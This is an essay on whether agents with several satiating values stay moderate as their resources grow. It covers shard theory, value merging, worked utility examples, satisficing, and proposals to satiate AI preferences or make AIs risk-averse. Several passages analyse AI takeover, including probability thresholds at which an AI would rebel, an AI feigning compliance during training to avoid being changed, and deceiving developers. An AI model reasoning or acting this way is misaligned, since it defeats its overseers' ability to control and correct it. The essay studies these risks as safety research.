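In the critic's second example, somebody who dislikes spiders accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. They never picture the night in detail, so they don't think of spiders and their dislike doesn't affect the decision. They wake with a spider on their nose. Another person, who knows that they hate spiders, can check any plan for spiders in advance, including kinds of plans they have never made before.

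A second commenter defended Turner. He thought the boy's old learned influences made him favour hard work over cake when he chose his goal, and then kept the goal in his mind for the rest of the week. Checking a plan for spiders also requires a dislike of spiders, since a person without one would note that the house was full of them and go anyway. On this view, the boy has extended his old value to a new situation, which is useful, but nothing new controls his choices.

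For moderation, a lot depends on exactly which goal the boy adopts. The critic suggested that he might conclude that it is good to work as much as possible, or perhaps to work more than a certain amount. These are very different conclusions, and his experience may not tell him which is right. Suppose that at school he felt an urge to work whenever he had done less than six hours in a day, and that the school day always ended at six. Let h be the hours he works. Both of these goals account for every urge he has had:

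A = h

B = min(h, 6)

Goals A and B are equal up to six hours, the limit of his experience. On the island he has sixteen waking hours. Under goal A he should work for all of them, but goal B is fully satisfied after six. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot work out what a person wants from their behaviour alone, and the boy has a similar problem working out what he wants himself. Unlike an outside observer, though, he can imagine a sixteen-hour day and notice whether it appeals to him.

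Turner's defender asked why anyone would arrive at the unlimited goal when the boy has noticed only that he feels drawn to work in certain situations. The critic agreed that this was a good objection and was unsure of the mechanism. This is the weakest part of the island argument. The story shows convincingly that people can carry a goal into unfamiliar surroundings, but the step from "I care about work" to "the more work the better" is still unexplained.

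### Merging values into one

The critic's larger claim was that a young mind takes its goals from its habits as they arise, but as it matures, it works out what each habit seems to be for and pursues those aims directly. Then it notices that the aims conflict and combines them into one utility function. The critic thought Goodhart's law would cause problems at this step, because the finished function might rank unusual outcomes in a way that none of the original values would have supported.

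For example, a kind person might start with separate inclinations not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend. On reflection, they decide that all three serve human welfare. They become a utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by the total welfare that results, and give up the rule against killing as an imperfect guide. They may then do terrible things with good intentions. The critic thought that most humans are still young and that nobody has yet finished combining their values. On this view, a superintelligent AI would finish, and would then be the kind of mind that *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) had argued against treating as the normal case. Shard theory would correctly describe minds before they reach that point.

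Combining values does not have to produce extremes. If the combined function caps each value, or gives it less weight the more it is satisfied, a person maximizing it would still divide their time. A person loses this moderation if the combination turns limited values into unlimited ones, or drops most of them in favour of the one that seems to explain the rest. The kind person does both, pursuing welfare without limit and no longer giving separate weight to the friend, the promise and the rule, each of which used to stop them at some point.

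ricraz, in *ricraz's shortform*, describes something similar. Ordinary moral habits, such as caring about other people's welfare, can join up into a part of the mind that pursues utilitarian goals through deliberate planning. In ricraz's view, simple habits and full agents lie on one gradual scale, and it is a mistake to think of shards as nothing more than habits. But *Value systematization*, by the same writer, notes that people's urge to do this varies greatly from one subject to another. Many want their moral views to follow from a few principles, while hardly anyone wants this for their taste in food. The post warns against generalizing from morality, and suggests that AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do.

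Someone could therefore have a single principle for ethics and still choose dinner by mood. This is only somewhat reassuring, because moral principles govern how a person treats everyone else, so relying on a single principle is more worrying in ethics than in choosing food.

Turner's defender thought that such mergers rarely happen. Plenty of children care about not killing people, cheering them up and being a good friend. The defender guessed that few of them drop these values when they become reflective adults with a general moral theory, even if they have a taste for philosophy, because holding the values makes them avoid any real attempt to suppress them. Such people may wear utilitarianism "as attire", still decide nearly everything by habit, and feel anxious at the thought of losing the rest of what they care about.

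The critic answered that this described people who do not take their ideologies seriously. Rationalists (people around forums such as LessWrong who practise clearer reasoning) and effective altruists (who use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good) do, or try to, and make a point of acting on abstract conclusions. The critic expected a superintelligence to take its beliefs seriously too. The defender thought members of these groups had changed their motives less than the critic believed, and suspected that most had found new justifications for old motives.

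Neither commenter had any figures. Even a reliable count showing that few people merge their values wouldn't settle the question, because both explanations predict it. An optimist would say that people's existing values had prevented the merger, and a pessimist would say that people had lacked the time and skill to complete it. A better test would be whether people merge their values more as they become more reflective and better able to act on their conclusions. The history of people who did live by one principle, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, is more informative than either commenter's guess.

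The critic also objected that shard theory seemed to predict too much stability. If established values reinforce themselves and keep new ones from forming, it is hard to see how adults ever adopt a demanding new outlook. The defender accepted that early values should be harder to change than late ones. But nostalgebraist's examples of converts suggest that existing values can't be all that resistant to change.

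### Pressure from training and pressure from within

Pessimists have another argument for merging, based on how minds are shaped. Suppose that training rewards an agent for success at some task in a huge variety of settings, many of them new. Training can't give the agent a ready-made habit for every setting, so it will tend to favour an agent that holds the goal explicitly and works out new habits when it needs them. Each new setting is like the boy's trip to the island. Some settings will also be so harsh that only an agent that devotes everything to the goal succeeds. Any other interest makes the agent less likely to succeed there, so training gradually removes it. The result would be an agent that pursues a single goal with everything it has.

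The argument shows at most that training pushes in this direction. An agent with quite different goals could do equally well if it understood the training and, to avoid being changed, behaved as the trainers wished. Success in training therefore doesn't show what the agent wants. Human history also offers some evidence against a strong push. In deserts, forests and Arctic winters, evolution favoured leaving descendants, but few people have made the number of their descendants their goal. They want food, company, sex, respect and the well-being of the children they actually have. Human values are still plural after some hundreds of thousands of years, although a pessimist can say that evolution is slow and that humans stopped halfway.

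A mind might also choose to merge its values because, as Rob Bensinger argued with his werewolf example, parts of a mind waste effort when they undo each other's work. Turner's defender doubted that the gain would usually be worth the trouble. Someone who values time with their family would serve that value badly by first working for several years on an exact ranking of every possible way to spend that time. Mistakes in the ranking could also be serious, so a mind that wanted to keep what it cared about would be nervous about handing control to a formula. If it needed helpers, it could make copies of itself, which would already share its values.

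The critic agreed that merging would be hard and risky for a young mind, but expected a strong superintelligence to find it trivial. The only remaining consideration would then be the waste, which would favour merging. The two disagreed little about people as they are now, but they differed over whether the caution that keeps a person's values apart would disappear once the person could combine them without error.

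### Is planning a separate faculty?

This reflected a disagreement about how minds plan. The critic believed that people have a general-purpose planner, distinct from their values, that can take up any goal. *Value Formation* describes such a planner. Given targets for some quantities in the agent's model of the world, it looks for actions that will bring those quantities as close to the targets as possible. It can be no better than the model, and it can't aim at anything the model doesn't yet represent. Habits supply the targets in a young mind, but the critic thought that in a mature mind the planner supplies its own and the habits are "cut out of the loop".

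Turner's defender thought that no such planner exists. In this account, planning is ordinary learned responses running several times in a row, with each thought serving as input for the next. The defender compared it to a GPT-style language model, which writes an essay by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, without a separate essay planner. For example, someone who likes diamonds might think of robbing a jewellery shop. The word "jewellery" brings diamonds to mind, which weakly triggers the liking for them, and the thought continues. If the next thought is of prison, other learned responses discourage the idea.

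Suppose the boy on the island considers working sixteen hours a day. If he plans by chaining together ordinary thoughts, he will imagine some of those days, including his grandmother eating supper alone. Because he cares about her, imagining this makes the plan less appealing, just as seeing it would. Any of his values can count against the plan at any step, so a longer plan gives them more chances to moderate it. If he instead uses a separate planner whose target is "work", his grandmother affects the plan only if he remembered to include her in the target. Otherwise, the planner may produce a schedule that would have made him wince if he had pictured it.

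The optimist's position is weaker than this makes it sound, because a person's values can count against an outcome only if the person imagines it. In the haunted house example, the defender agreed with the critic that someone who never thinks about spiders will decide without regard to them, whichever account of planning is right. People can easily picture a lonely supper but can hardly picture the effect of a policy on ten million strangers. Turner and Pope's own example, that people help a drowning child in front of them and neglect one far away, shows the same limitation. A person who gained a great deal of power would make many decisions whose effects they could represent only as figures in a report, and figures have never come to trigger most of their values.

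Greater intelligence might help here, since a mind with a richer imagination would trigger more of its own objections. Or a smarter mind might plan more in abstractions, as good chess players and economists do, and trigger fewer. The participants in the thread did not resolve this. The critic said the separate planner was a fairly strong assumption, and the defender's chain of habits was an assumption too. Even the critic saw no sharp boundary between habits that deal with the world and habits that manage other habits.

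Most people can recognize both descriptions in themselves. They can pursue a goal for weeks against their inclinations, as when revising for an exam. They also abandon sensible plans because something feels wrong, and find out the reason later. This suggests that people can plan towards an explicit goal while their other values keep some power to interrupt. The commenters disagreed about how much of that power would survive a large gain in self-control.

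### Turner's unfinished definition

For Turner's argument to reassure anyone, it has to be possible to tell a value-child from an evaluation-child in general. Turner's post includes a short program meant to sketch how an agent of the better kind might plan to make diamonds. It begins with a plan to do nothing. It then thinks of five changes to the plan, predicts the consequences of each, and adopts a change if its diamond-valuing part rates the result above the current plan. It repeats this to look for further improvements. (As printed, the code predicts the consequences of the old plan each time and not of the changed one, so it would never find an improvement, but the intention is clear.)

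A commenter whom Turner calls Rohin was surprised by it, because it looked to him like a standard goal-seeking agent, a loop that keeps changing a plan to get a higher number out of a grader. He asked why other graders were so dangerous if that was safe. Turner answered that an optimizer that uses a grader is a "grader-optimizer" only if its main motive is the grader's output. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he wants to have fun rather than get a high rating.

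Rohin accepted that an agent obsessed with the rating might plot to trick the grader, and that Turner's program would reject such a plot. But he wanted a definition that covered the AI training methods Turner was criticizing, such as training an AI to do what humans would approve of, and that left out Turner's own program. The definition also had to show why those methods would probably end in disaster, for a reason that didn't apply equally to his program. Turner tried several definitions and judged none of them sufficient. He admitted he was "somewhat confused" about exactly where to draw the line, which was why he had relied on examples.

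Another reader suggested that there might be no line. The agents that Turner likes tend to look for plans close to familiar ones, rely on rules of thumb, know their own weaknesses and start with a good goal. Each of these features comes in degrees, and an agent can have one without the others. If this is right, some of value-child's good behaviour comes from his limits. Turner's program considers five changes at a time, and if they are small, it stays near plans it understands. With millions of larger changes to choose from, it would depend much more on its ability to foresee its own mistakes.

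Turner's best reply was that people with different values think of different plans, as well as rating the same plans differently. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman have spent years noticing different things, so each has ideas that would never occur to the other. Similarly, an agent that has earned its rewards by pleasing a grader will have learned to think about the grader, while one that has earned them by making diamonds will mostly think about diamonds. Turner's reply fits well with Millidge's account of habit and explains why honest people seldom have to resist elaborate schemes for deceiving themselves.

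Rohin did not dispute that, but pointed out that the safety now came from the agent's history of rewards, and Turner had not explained how to arrange the right history. The mother can shape her son's values only by praising and scolding him, and he may learn something slightly different from what she intended. Rohin imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging things that require hard work, so he signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

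The boy sincerely holds a value very close to the right one, but it leads him to an extreme because it sets no limit on how much difficulty is enough. He isn't deceiving his mother or himself, and he has no grader to exploit. At an ordinary school, he would have to stop when he ran out of hard courses. If he had unlimited tutors, he would need some other reason to stop, such as wanting to pass, to sleep or to see his friends.

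## A balanced spender given a thousand times the budget

A boy given unlimited tutors has more of a useful resource, but he is no cleverer than before. This kind of capability gain is the easiest to study on paper, because the budget can grow while a person's skill and values stay fixed.

Suppose that Nora divides her budget among her home (a), her friends (b), her music (c) and land (y). A unit of each costs the same, and her utility is

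U = 40 ln a + 30 ln b + 30 ln c + y

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount every time a quantity doubles, so each extra unit of a, b or c adds less than the one before. When Nora has spent 10 units on her home, one more adds about 4 to her utility, but when she has spent 40, one more adds about 1. Each unit of land adds 1, however much land she has.

With a budget of 100 units, Nora spends 40 on her home, 30 on her friends, 30 on her music and none on land. At that point, one more unit spent on any of the first three would add about as much value as a unit spent on land. Then her budget rises to 100,000. Every unit beyond the first 100 does more good when spent on land, so she spends 99,900 units, or 99.9% of her budget, on land.

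Omar has the same utility function without the y. With 100 units he lives exactly as Nora does. With 100,000 he spends 40,000 on his home, 30,000 on his friends and 30,000 on his music, and he would keep these proportions at any budget. Nobody watching them both live on 100 units could tell them apart, and Nora herself might not know that she would buy land if she had 100,000.

The optimist and pessimist readings of Nora are both partly right. With 100 units, she is moderate both because she has several values that satiate, as an optimist would say, and because she is too poor to be extreme.

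### When land wins

As with oxygen and wealth, even a faint liking for land will eventually dominate her spending, and its strength only affects how large her budget must be before it does. If she cared about land a thousandth as much, she would buy none until her budget passed 100,000, and land would reach 99.9% of her spending at 100 million. A person could have such a liking all their life and never be rich enough to act on it.

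Nora's liking for land could also weaken as she buys more, but more slowly than her other likings do, so that land contributes 2√y instead of y. Or every unit could be as attractive as the last, but she minds pushing her neighbours out more as she takes more land. Then land might contribute y − y²/2000. The table gives the share of her budget she spends on land in each case.

| Budget | Constant liking (y) | Slowly weakening liking (2√y) | Constant liking, growing regret (y − y²/2000) |
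|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 8% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 38% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 73% | 1% |

With the square root, land still comes to dominate, though Nora's home, friends and music also grow a lot. With regret, she looks like a land hoarder at 1,000 units, but she never buys more than 1,000 units of land, because beyond that point another unit would bother her more than it pleased her.

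This is the optimists' argument about competing values, and it holds at every budget in the table as long as Nora's regret keeps growing with the harm. If she stopped noticing departures after the first hundred families had left, her regret would level off while the appeal of land kept growing, and she would go back to buying.

### Who bears the cost

Nora doesn't spend any less on her home, friends and music when she becomes rich. In the original example they still get their 100 units, and her daily life might feel much the same. The danger is to other people who need land.

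Omar also spends 100,000 units, and a home that costs 40,000 takes up land too. But he has much less reason to fight for more. Doubling a budget of 100,000 units adds 100,000 to Nora's utility and only about 69 to Omar's. Suppose breaking a promise lowers either one's utility by 500. Nora would break it for slightly more than 500 extra units, about half a percent of her budget. Omar would break it only if doing so multiplied his budget by about 148.

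So a fixed scruple that easily restrains Omar hardly restrains Nora once the prizes are large. How someone spends a surplus is a separate question from how much they would do to get one, but a want that never weakens leads to worse behavior in both cases.

### Whether people have a want like Nora's

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers a hopeful version of Nora's story. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. As people get richer, their selfish wants seem to be satisfied quickly, and their wish to do good more slowly or not at all. If so, anyone with even a weak wish to do good would spend nearly all their money on it once they were rich enough.

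Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most of a very large fortune would go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, but they doubt that those preferences would be kind. Someone could think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Others might want only to have more than a rival, and no amount would be enough if the rival kept up.

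Forethought offers one piece of evidence about the rich. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. So an unsatiated wish to do good does not dominate at this level of wealth, at least not yet. Forethought treats this as weak evidence, and it is even weaker evidence about whether billionaires have some other want like Nora's. A billionaire who leaves most of the money invested may want to own as much as possible, but may also enjoy running a company or plan to give everything away at eighty. Studies of workers and lottery winners measure satiation more directly, though with much smaller sums.

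Some people openly hold values that never satiate. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls an ethical view unbounded if there is no upper limit to the value a future could contain. Its example is total utilitarianism without risk aversion, on which adding more happy people always makes the world better. A person who sincerely holds this view has a term like y in their ethics, although they may not live by it.

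Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls linear preferences, in which each unit counts as much as the last, "reasonably likely". This is a judgement about what people may want in future, not a measurement of current preferences. The paper also describes how such preferences could turn out well. In its example, each person cares a thousand times more about "self-sims", which only they value, than about "consensium", which everyone values. If they all agree to spend their resources on consensium, each gets a million times as much of it, and the result is a thousand times better by everyone's standards.

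Bargains can also work between people like Nora and people like Omar. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine most of humanity turning the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while a group of total utilitarians settles every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they wanted. But a bargain does little for people who have nothing to offer and nobody to speak for them, and these may be the people whose land Nora buys.

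### Ten objects and a surplus

An agent with limited wants can still spend without limit on making sure they are met. An agent that wants only ten objects, for example, might be 99% sure it has succeeded once it has made them. Inspections could raise that to 99.9%, and guards to 99.99%. Each step adds about a tenth as much certainty as the one before, but the agent has no other use for its resources, so it keeps going until it has spent them all.

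Nick Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an AI that has to make a million paperclips and can never be completely sure it has. A reader of Forethought's newsletter recently raised the same worry about an AI that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources to be sure it measured correctly. The reader proposed training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility, so that each additional unit is worth less to them. That can't be enough by itself, because the ten-object agent already gets no utility from further objects.

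Another remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that stops once its expected result is good enough. If it counted each object as one point and aimed for an expected score of nine, it could stop when it was 90% sure of having ten objects. Stuart Armstrong objected in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to change itself has no reason not to become a maximizer, since that is a very easy way to reach its target.

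A competing value works better. Suppose that every 1,000 units spent on checking reduces the agent's remaining doubt to a tenth, and that its utility is

U = 100P + ln b

where P is the probability that it has its ten objects and b is its spending on something else it mildly enjoys. With 100,000 units the agent spends about 4,300 on checking. It accepts a chance of failure of about one in 22,000 and spends the other 95,700 units on b.

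That stops the endless checking, but the agent still uses its whole budget. It would leave resources alone only if using them had a downside, such as effort or a dislike of meddling. If we drop b and give each unit spent a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops after about 2,400 units and leaves 97,600 untouched. If a capability gain cut that penalty to a thousandth of its value, the agent would still spend only about 5,400 units. This assumes each round of checking is as effective as the last. If doubt fell more slowly, cutting the penalty would increase spending much more.

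People usually have something else to do that competes with checking. A man who has locked his front door might go back once to make sure, but he also has a train to catch. A pessimist could reply that, with enough money, the man could pay someone to watch the door all day and still catch his train. Competing values restrain people partly because they require the same time and money, so they restrain people less when there is plenty of both. But a rich man who dislikes living behind guards would still have a reason not to hire one.

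### Habits that meet a large sum

Nora's utility function and the ten-object agent's both leave out motives that depend on context, such as Turner's candy rules. These rules push a person towards actions in certain situations but do not assign a value to two tonnes of candy. Making a person with such motives richer mostly puts them in situations they have never been in.

Grace imagines a system made of a huge number of reflexes, such as one that moves it north whenever it is in the hallway. These could keep a house tidy, but the system would not look for strange new ways to tidy, and it might not tidy reliably in an unfamiliar building. It also would not tend to become more consistent unless some of its reflexes led it to work on itself. Grace thinks more sophisticated AIs could be similar. An AI that tried to make Walmart profitable might forecast demand and plan strategy without ever considering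 using nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because it did not learn to do that sort of thing.

A man with fixed habits who received a thousand times his usual income would still pay his rent, buy a round of drinks on Fridays and pick up a book when he passed the bookshop. He would have no habit for spending most of the money, so he would leave it in the bank and stay moderate without having decided anything.

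Some of his other habits now have different effects. He has always settled quarrels with neighbours by offering to pay for something, which used to mean a bottle of wine. Now he buys the house next door, and when the people beyond it complain about the building work, he buys theirs too. He may also lack a habit he now needs. He would be reluctant to dismiss a cleaner he saw every day, but he may feel no such reluctance about signing a form to close a factory he has acquired.

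This kind of growth makes behaviour harder to predict, which is different from making it more single-minded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to foresee how they will apply to a new case. The man's friends could probably guess much of what he would do with his money, but they might not be able to do the same for an AI.

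If the man starts to ask what the money is for, he may settle on an explicit goal, as the boy on the island did. His behavior then depends on whether that goal satiates and how far ahead he looks. Grace gives the example of a chess player who mainly wants to win the current game before the clock runs out. Stopping to gather resources for better chess would only waste the player's time. People often have goals for the next few years but rarely for the next century, and many of their goals would therefore expire before they could use a vast fortune.

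### How far the pursuit has to go

Carlsmith has also examined value fragility, the claim that when two agents have slightly different values, a future that one optimizes very intensely will usually be worth little to the other. If this is true, people have reason to fear any very powerful agent whose values are not exactly their own, including another person.

Carlsmith asks whether the optimization has to be extreme. For an AI that wants paperclips, it hardly does, because even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips produces very little that people value. But paperclips are far from human values. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest that learned slightly odd versions of these ideas would probably act much like a correctly trained one most of the time. Some extremity seems necessary for such similar values to lead to very different results, though Carlsmith leaves open how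 much.

The budget example can show what kind of small error matters. Suppose Omar hires a steward to spend his money, and the steward divides it 44–28–28 instead of 40–30–30. At any budget, Omar loses as much utility as if he had lost a third of one percent of his money. If the steward forgets about music, the result is terrible, again at any budget. But suppose the steward gets Omar's weights right and also has a faint liking for land, 0.01y. The steward buys no land until the budget passes 10,000, but at 100,000 spends 90% of it on land.

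Grace doubts that value is so fragile that getting it slightly wrong would be disastrous. Yudkowsky argued for fragility by leaving out a whole component of value. Without boredom, for example, the future might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to a child drawing a face without a nose. Programs that learn to generate faces from many examples almost never leave out the nose, and their errors tend to be small. Grace also cannot think of a slight difference in values that would plausibly remain after a lot of training and still lead an AI to cause a disaster.

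The steward's liking for land is a candidate. It is tiny in the formula, and no test with a budget below 10,000 would reveal it. But the example does not show that training tends to produce such likings, and Grace's observation about faces is some evidence that learned errors are usually milder.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI. If part of an agent's values can always be served better with more resources, that part will eventually dominate how the agent uses its resources. But it is a further assumption that the agent's values include such a part. The familiar picture of a paperclip maximizer also assumes that the agent values each additional paperclip equally, cares about the distant future as much as the present, and cares only about outcomes. An agent that refuses to lie, for example, doesn't uphold that value any better by acquiring more resources.

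A resource-hungry component may dominate an AI's spending but have little influence on its decision to seize power. Carlsmith considers an AI that can get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. Suppose its developers guarantee it the small amount, and a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. It should rebel only if its chance of success is above 99%. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally, and was offered a thousandth of the total, should rebel at any chance above 0.1%.

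This restraint disappears if rebellion is easy and safe. The last 1% is then enough reason to rebel, unless the AI objects to taking over or to what it would have to do to succeed. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could apply even to quite virtuous AIs, which might look for a way to take control without breaking any of their rules.

Carlsmith suggests that an agent could also care directly about how things go by other people's standards. Suppose Nora values the land she leaves to her neighbours, d, at 10 ln d. She will leave them ten units whether her budget is 1,000 or 100,000. That could be plenty for a few neighbours with modest needs, but a growing town would need more. Carlsmith has not found a strong reason to accept the common view that a world with several competing powers would be safer than a world with one, if none of the powers shares one's own values. For example, someone who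 needs land gains little if Nora has to share it with a rival who wants it for golf.

### Satisfying an AI's cheap wants

If an AI's unintended wants are like Omar's, and people can easily satisfy most of them, it may be sensible to do so. Alex Mallen proposed this in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026). Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly. An AI might similarly want a high score from a grader, which its developers can easily give it. If they refuse, they give it a reason to deceive them.

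Mallen suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. They then give it this payment for every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. An AI with only cheap wants should then rebel only if its chance of success exceeds 99% of its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is 90% confident that they will, the threshold is about 89%.

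One purpose of the payment is to let the AI's better motives take over. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is much less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found a spilled bag of kibble. Developers who ask an AI for research they can't easily check are like the trainer who can't see the dog. A well-fed dog might help because it likes the trainer, or it might go to sleep. Mallen accepts that a satiated AI could likewise try less hard, but thinks a little training might correct this.

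Nora's case shows the main risk. Her other wants kept her from buying land only until she had the money to satisfy them. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% modest, needing few resources to satisfy, and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once the modest wants are satisfied, the ambitious 10% determines nearly everything the AI does. The modest wants still give it a strong reason not to get caught, because developers would stop satisfying them. So the proposal is safest when developers already have good evidence that the AI has no ambitious motives. Mallen does not expect it to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity.

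It is also hard to learn what an AI wants. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a donation to charity and a 90% chance of something cheap that it would like more, the model chose the donation in one trial and rejected both options in the other. It mostly denied having such preferences. Those denials could be true, or the model could have learned that developers disapprove of these preferences.

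Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that all their wants for resources satiate. They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and would otherwise have a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment. About $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would hold out for about 98% of the universe.

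These preferences are consistent, even though they look foolish. They satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can lead the AI through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. A mind that had reconciled all its values could therefore have a valid utility function and still settle for $394.

The function also differs from Omar's in how it treats risk. With 100 units, Omar would never bet them all on a coin toss, but with 100,000 he would hardly notice a 100-unit bet. The AI's willingness to take a given gamble does not change as it gets richer. Thornley and MacAskill say this makes the function a poor model of people and a good target for AI training. They still think diminishing returns are plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. Most people prefer a salary to a small chance of ruling everyone. That supports the optimist reading,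 but only for people whose takeover attempt might fail. If the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay, no payment will be enough, and the same could be true of a person.

Early experiments suggest that training can at least produce the right tendency. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training made models with 9 to 31 billion parameters more averse to risk, including in situations unlike those they were trained on. The paper leaves open whether the models' preferences are consistent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation.

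Some leading models become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured what share of a gamble's expected value models would give up to avoid the risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The stronger models may be copying a human pattern from their training data, or later training may have taught them to be more careful when more is at stake. Either way, a fund manager who tested one of them on a small account would be misled about how it would invest the whole fund.

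## Cab drivers, lottery winners and the idea of having enough

Nora and Omar would always accept a bigger budget, because even Omar would gain a little from it. Many people say they would eventually have enough and wouldn't want more even if it were free. If they are right about themselves, wealth alone could not make them extreme, because they would stop accumulating it.

Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about why people settle for enough. Some think people do so because they can't work out what would be best, which is close to the pessimist reading. Others think having enough is itself a reason to stop, even for someone who could easily get more.

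### Settling for good enough

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Herbert Simon blamed limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation. He had seen the problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the aims but kept quarrelling over whether to spend money on maintenance or on supervising play. According to his economics books, they should have moved money around until the last dollar did as much good in one use as in the other. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

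Simon concluded that people in this position form an idea of how good an option they should be able to find, search until they find one that good, and take it. He called this simpler method satisficing. With experience, people raise their standard when good options are plentiful and lower it when good options are scarce.

If people settle because they can't calculate, they should settle less once they can. Simon mentions one such case. Economists broadly agreed that American firms had cut their stocks of goods significantly after adopting formal methods for deciding when to reorder and how much. The firms had not been holding back out of contentment, and they moved closer to the optimum when they got the means. (A firm with a well-run warehouse is hardly an extremist, though.)

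Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, argued that a person can reasonably pass up a benefit just because they already have enough. In one example, a man selling his house gets a firm offer at a price he considers good. The buyer doesn't expect an answer for several days, so the seller could wait for a better bid at no risk, but he accepts at once. In another, an office worker who has had a good lunch sits next to a refrigerator full of free snacks. She would enjoy one, and she is neither dieting nor busy, but she feels fine as she is and doesn't take it.

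In Slote's third example, a fairy-tale hero has one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He could have asked for far more, and he sticks to his request when the wish-granter asks if he is sure. Such stories are full of warnings about human folly, but Slote points out that they don't usually treat this wish as foolish.

The wish is a thought experiment in which the hero becomes more capable. He could have more just by asking, and he has no search to cut short, so Simon's explanation doesn't apply to him. He isn't an ascetic either, because he wants to be well off up to a point, while an ascetic tries to have as little as possible. He also doesn't limit his wealth in order to be happier. Slote says the hero could admit he would be better off with more and still not want it.

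The story shows that people understand such a wish, but not that they would make it. It also concerns only the hero's own comfort. Someone who wanted no more money for himself might still use a second wish to wipe out malaria, and so might the people Yudkowsky and Soares questioned.

### Can it be rational to refuse the better option?

Slote reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's objection that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote replies that people don't always need a reason of that kind, because someone facing two equally good options can take either. This doesn't help much when one option is better. His stronger reply is that, for a moderate person, the fact that great wealth is far more than they need is a reason against it, even though a maximizer wouldn't see it as one.

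Michael Byron, in his *Introduction* to the collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, uses two bottles of wine to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose he prefers Zinfandel to Shiraz and has one of each. If his preference already reflects all his reasons, it is hard to see how he could justify opening the Shiraz by calling it satisfactory. Byron suggests that rationality may impose only limited duties, as morality does on some views, and that people can meet them without doing the best thing possible.

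This defence gives up the idea that reason only finds means to ends. Byron (1998), in *Satisficing and optimality*, had argued that theories based on that idea cannot consistently accommodate satisficing. Dreier (2009), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, adds that a person's good may not be definable independently of what they should aim at. If so, it makes little sense to say that the hero aims at less than his own good.

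The answer matters less for predicting what the hero will do. Whether he is refusing something good or extra wealth would not be good for him, he stops at comfort when he could have had a palace. Anyone worried about what he would do with more power needs to know whether he really has a limit and whether it stays the same.

In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which are often confused in this debate. Satisficing is a rule for when to stop searching, whereas moderation concerns how much a person wants. Someone who will be satisfied with nothing less than a million dollars by age thirty is an immoderate satisficer. A careful optimizer may want only a small house and a quiet job.

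In an example from Byron, satisficing leads to the most extreme choice. A man at the racetrack would be satisfied to win more than $100, or to lose his $10 stake, since he would at least have had a chance. He would not be satisfied to win a smaller sum or to go home without betting. Under Simon's rule, he should back the 24-to-1 outsider, because that is the only choice with no unsatisfactory outcome.

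Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often sensible within one part of life, because a person who looked for the perfect house would have no time for anything else. But if a seller who prefers more money receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment, and both are satisfactory, the fact that the lower offer is satisfactory can't be a reason to choose it over the higher one. Slote accepts that the moderate seller may take the higher offer when both are firm.

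Slote and Schmidtz still disagree about the seller who won't wait. Schmidtz suspects that people find the seller reasonable because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, and that they can't ignore that risk just because Slote tells them to. Similarly, people who say they have enough may be allowing for drawbacks of seeking more that are so familiar they no longer notice them, and might change their minds if those drawbacks really disappeared.

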